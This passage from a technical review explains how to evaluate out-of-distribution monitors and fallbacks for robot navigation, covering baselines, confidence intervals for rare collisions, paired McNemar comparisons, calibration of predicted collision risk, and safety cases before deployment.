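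### What to compare with

A fair test uses the same trips for the combined system and for simpler alternatives:

| Alternative | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Planner alone | Whether adding the monitor and fallback helps |
| Fallback alone | What the faster planner gains, and at what risk |
| Planner with fixed wider margins | Whether constant caution would work as well as an alarm |
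| Random switching, equally often | Whether the alarms come at useful times |

A fixed safety margin is a useful baseline because it can prevent almost as many collisions as a more complex method, as in the tests of DR²-MPPI. Random switching is also worth testing, since a cautious fallback can reduce accidents even when the alarms contain no information. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that decide when a learned controller should call on an expert, includes controllers that always use the expert, never use it or choose at random.

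Ward and colleagues tested the learned planner and the fallback separately in their cave study, but they did not test random switching. Their averages allow a rough estimate of the success rate if one controller were chosen at random for each flight, with the odds set to match the combined system's average flight time. In PILLARS, the fallback would be used on about 72% of flights and the expected success rate would be 87%, compared with 92% for the combined system. In CHAMBER, the fallback would be used on about 13% of flights and the expected success rate would be 77%, compared with 84%. The monitor seems to do better than chance, but with 100 flights per method, the gaps of five and seven points could be sampling error.

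Beating random alarms is a low standard, because in *RESCUE* even a monitor with its scores deliberately reversed did so in all four test settings. A perfect detector provides a useful upper limit. Pham and colleagues built a guard that blocks risky forward movements and turns the robot away. In tests where walls stopped the robot, the guard raised one system's success rate from 50.5% to 57.4%. With perfect knowledge of the walls, the guard raised the rate to 62.6%, so better detection could have added about five points without changing the response.

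### How researchers create the shift

Researchers usually create distribution shift themselves, which lets them repeat the same change with every controller. They move the robot to a new map, as in the cave study, or make pedestrians behave differently, as in the tests of SODA-MPC. They can also push the robot, add sensor noise, change the friction or drive on terrain absent from the training data.

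These choices can make a detector seem better than it would be in ordinary use, as the abrupt charge in SODA-MPC's tests may have done. If the designers have seen the altered conditions, they may choose features or thresholds that suit those conditions. If every altered run is dangerous and every normal run is safe, unfamiliarity perfectly predicts danger in the test. A better test also includes harmless novelties, such as a repainted shopfront, and familiar dangers, such as a child stepping off the kerb.

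Some researchers deliberately test the hardest cases. *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) tested a walking robot among hanging cardboard tubes thin enough to be hard for its laser scanner to detect. The robot had four collisions in ten trials with its safety filter off, and none with the filter on. Trials like these can expose a weakness, but they don't show how often a robot would meet such obstacles.

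A test is more convincing if it includes whole kinds of shift that were held back during development. For example, developers could tune a monitor on rain and glare, and another team could test it on snow and worn motors. Testers can also record ordinary drives at new sites, as Kang and Seo did, so that they don't have to invent the hazards. This takes longer because most driving is uneventful.

### How many runs are enough

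A run without a collision is weak evidence when collisions are rare. If the true chance of a collision is p, the chance of n independent runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a collision | Upper limit on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

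SODA-MPC had no collisions in ten runs with a charging pedestrian, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26% in that setting. Tests on real robots are often this small. *CARE* (2025), a study of collision avoidance for camera-guided robots, used 20 trials for each combination of robot and method in one of its experiments.

Comparing two success rates requires more runs. For two methods tested on n₁ and n₂ independent runs, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

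(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

In PILLARS, the combined cave system succeeded in 92% of 100 flights and FlowMPPI in 71%. This is a clear improvement of 21 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 31. In CHAMBER, the rates were 84% and 76%, and the interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 19 points, so the combined system may have been much better there, or slightly worse. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), reliably distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per method.

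Trials are often not independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which robots do several jobs without a reset between them, warns that each job depends on the state left by earlier ones. It recommends either treating the whole run as one observation or accounting for the dependence.

The claim being tested also determines what to count. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that support for a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. Similarly, support for a claim about navigation in unseen places depends on the number of places tested. The 100 flights in CHAMBER give a fairly precise success rate for CHAMBER, but because they all took place in one cavern, they provide little evidence of how much results would vary between caverns.

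### Using the same trips for both methods

Ward and colleagues tested every method on the same 100 pairs of start and goal positions in each environment, so they could have compared the methods flight by flight. Only the pairs where one method succeeded and the other failed help to show which method is better. In CHAMBER, the combined system succeeded eight more times than FlowMPPI, but the published totals don't show on how many pairs their outcomes differed.

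Suppose the combined system succeeded on eight flights where FlowMPPI failed, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur in only 0.8% of such tests. If the combined system instead succeeded on 20 flights where FlowMPPI failed and failed on 12 where FlowMPPI succeeded, the net gain would still be eight flights, but chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time. These percentages come from McNemar's test, which treats each flight on which the outcomes differ as a fair coin toss.

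Comparing runs with and without a guard on the same routes can give a much more precise estimate of its effect. In tests where walls stopped the robot, the guard designed by Pham and colleagues turned 173 of one system's failures into successes and 46 of its successes into failures across 1,839 routes, a net gain of 6.9 percentage points. The confidence interval for this gain is about 3.7 to 10.1 points if the two sets of runs are treated as independent, but about 5.4 to 8.5 if they are paired by route. Pairing also shows how often the guard turned a success into a failure, which the net gain alone would hide.

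### Comparing predicted risk with actual contact

Some planners calculate a probability of collision for each rollout. The probabilities are calibrated if, for example, collisions occur on about 5% of the steps where the planner predicts a 5% risk. A limit on predicted risk can't control the real risk if the predictions are badly wrong.

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) tests a planner called DUCCT-MPPI in Nav2. The planner combines uncertainty about the robot's position with uncertainty about where pedestrians will go. It adds the predicted collision risk to each rollout's cost and rejects rollouts whose risk exceeds a limit. The robot had to travel 36 m along a simulated corridor with few landmarks, which made its position uncertain. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot reached the goal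 area, with at least 100 runs per setting.

| Crowd | Nav2's MPPI | DRA-MPPI | DUCCT-MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 crossing, 3 passing | 91% | 86% | 97% |
| 6 crossing, 6 passing | 63% | 75% | 91% |
| 9 crossing, 9 passing | 48% | 50% | 78% |

The lead in the densest crowd is too large to plausibly be due to chance. But even DUCCT-MPPI's successful runs there included contact on 4.2% of time steps, or about two seconds of a 48-second trip. Contact means that the centres of the robot and a pedestrian were less than 0.8 m apart, so it includes some near misses.

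To test calibration, Serfling and colleagues compared the predicted risk P for the next step with the outcome C, which is 1 for contact and 0 otherwise. They used two standard scores, both better when lower:

Brier score = average of (P − C)²

log loss = −average of [C log P + (1 − C) log(1 − P)]

Log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A contact adds 6.9 to the sum if the predicted risk was 0.1%, but 3.9 if it was 2%. They then deliberately made the position estimates and the pedestrian forecasts either too certain or too uncertain. These are the results for the densest crowd:

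| Pedestrian forecasts | Position estimates | Success | Predicted risk | Actual contact | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too certain | Too certain | 88% | 0.09% | 4.82% | 0.047 | 1.04 |
| Too certain | Too uncertain | 47% | 0.04% | 5.31% | 0.053 | 1.16 |
| Too uncertain | Too certain | 95% | 1.59% | 4.06% | 0.035 | 0.13 |
| Too uncertain | Too uncertain | 67% | 0.76% | 4.83% | 0.045 | 0.20 |

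The planner underestimated the risk in every row, by a factor of more than 50 when both inputs understated the uncertainty. The log loss shows this much more clearly than the Brier score, which hardly shows it at all. Because contact is rare, always predicting zero risk would give a Brier score of 0.048 in the first row, almost the same as the planner's 0.047.

Part of the underestimate may arise because the published formula for predicted risk uses a square 0.8 m wide around the robot, while the test counts contact anywhere within a circle of 0.8 m radius, which has about three times the area. The paper also gives inconsistent risk limits, with one formula allowing a risk of up to 5% and another rejecting a rollout only above 95%.

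Adding uncertainty sometimes made the robot less cautious. When the pedestrian forecasts were already uncertain, adding uncertainty to the position estimates lowered the success rate from 95% to 67%, halved the predicted risk and made the robot faster. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution. If a pedestrian is equally likely to be anywhere in a 1 m² area, a robot covering half of it has a 50% chance of contact. If the same probability is spread over 10 m², the calculated chance falls to 5%, even though all that has changed is that the pedestrian's position is less certain. Using a fixed extra clearance avoids this problem.

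Dilution may not be the whole explanation. Uncertain position estimates also lowered the success rate, from 88% to 47%, when the pedestrian forecasts were too certain. The researchers changed the position uncertainty by adjusting the localization program's noise settings, which can make its estimates less accurate as well as less certain. They published calibration scores for the four altered settings but not for the default one. The tests also changed the planner's inputs rather than the robot's surroundings, so they don't show how calibration would change in an unfamiliar place.

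### Evidence before deployment

Hodge and colleagues describe how developers can turn test results into a safety case, a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the robot may operate. They then work out how each learned component could contribute to an accident and set safety requirements for it.

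The requirements for an OOD detector should be measurable. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate, rather than asking for "a robust OOD detector". They also recommend keeping verification data separate from training data and having independent testers include cases near the limits of the model's performance. If the model fails, developers return to an earlier stage to collect more data or revise the requirements. Someone must approve the safety case before deployment.

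A detection requirement should be tied to the robot's motion. For a delivery robot, it could state that the monitor must detect a loss of grip soon enough for the robot to stop within the free space ahead. Closed-loop tests would then check the braking and the fallback as well as the alarm. Demonstrating a low accident rate through driving alone would be slow. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot has fewer than one collision per 1,000 km takes about 3,000 km of collision-free driving, or 1,500 deliveries of 2 km each.

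The evidence must also stay valid after deployment. Hodge and colleagues recommend that the robot keep checking its safety requirements and log any violations, because these could invalidate the safety case. An alarm may lead developers to retrain the model and the detector and to revise the safety case. *Towards Safe World Models* treats the deployed system as a specific combination of model, planner, monitor thresholds and controller versions. It recommends checking after an update whether the thresholds have drifted, whether the fallback still works, and whether previously fixed failures have returned.
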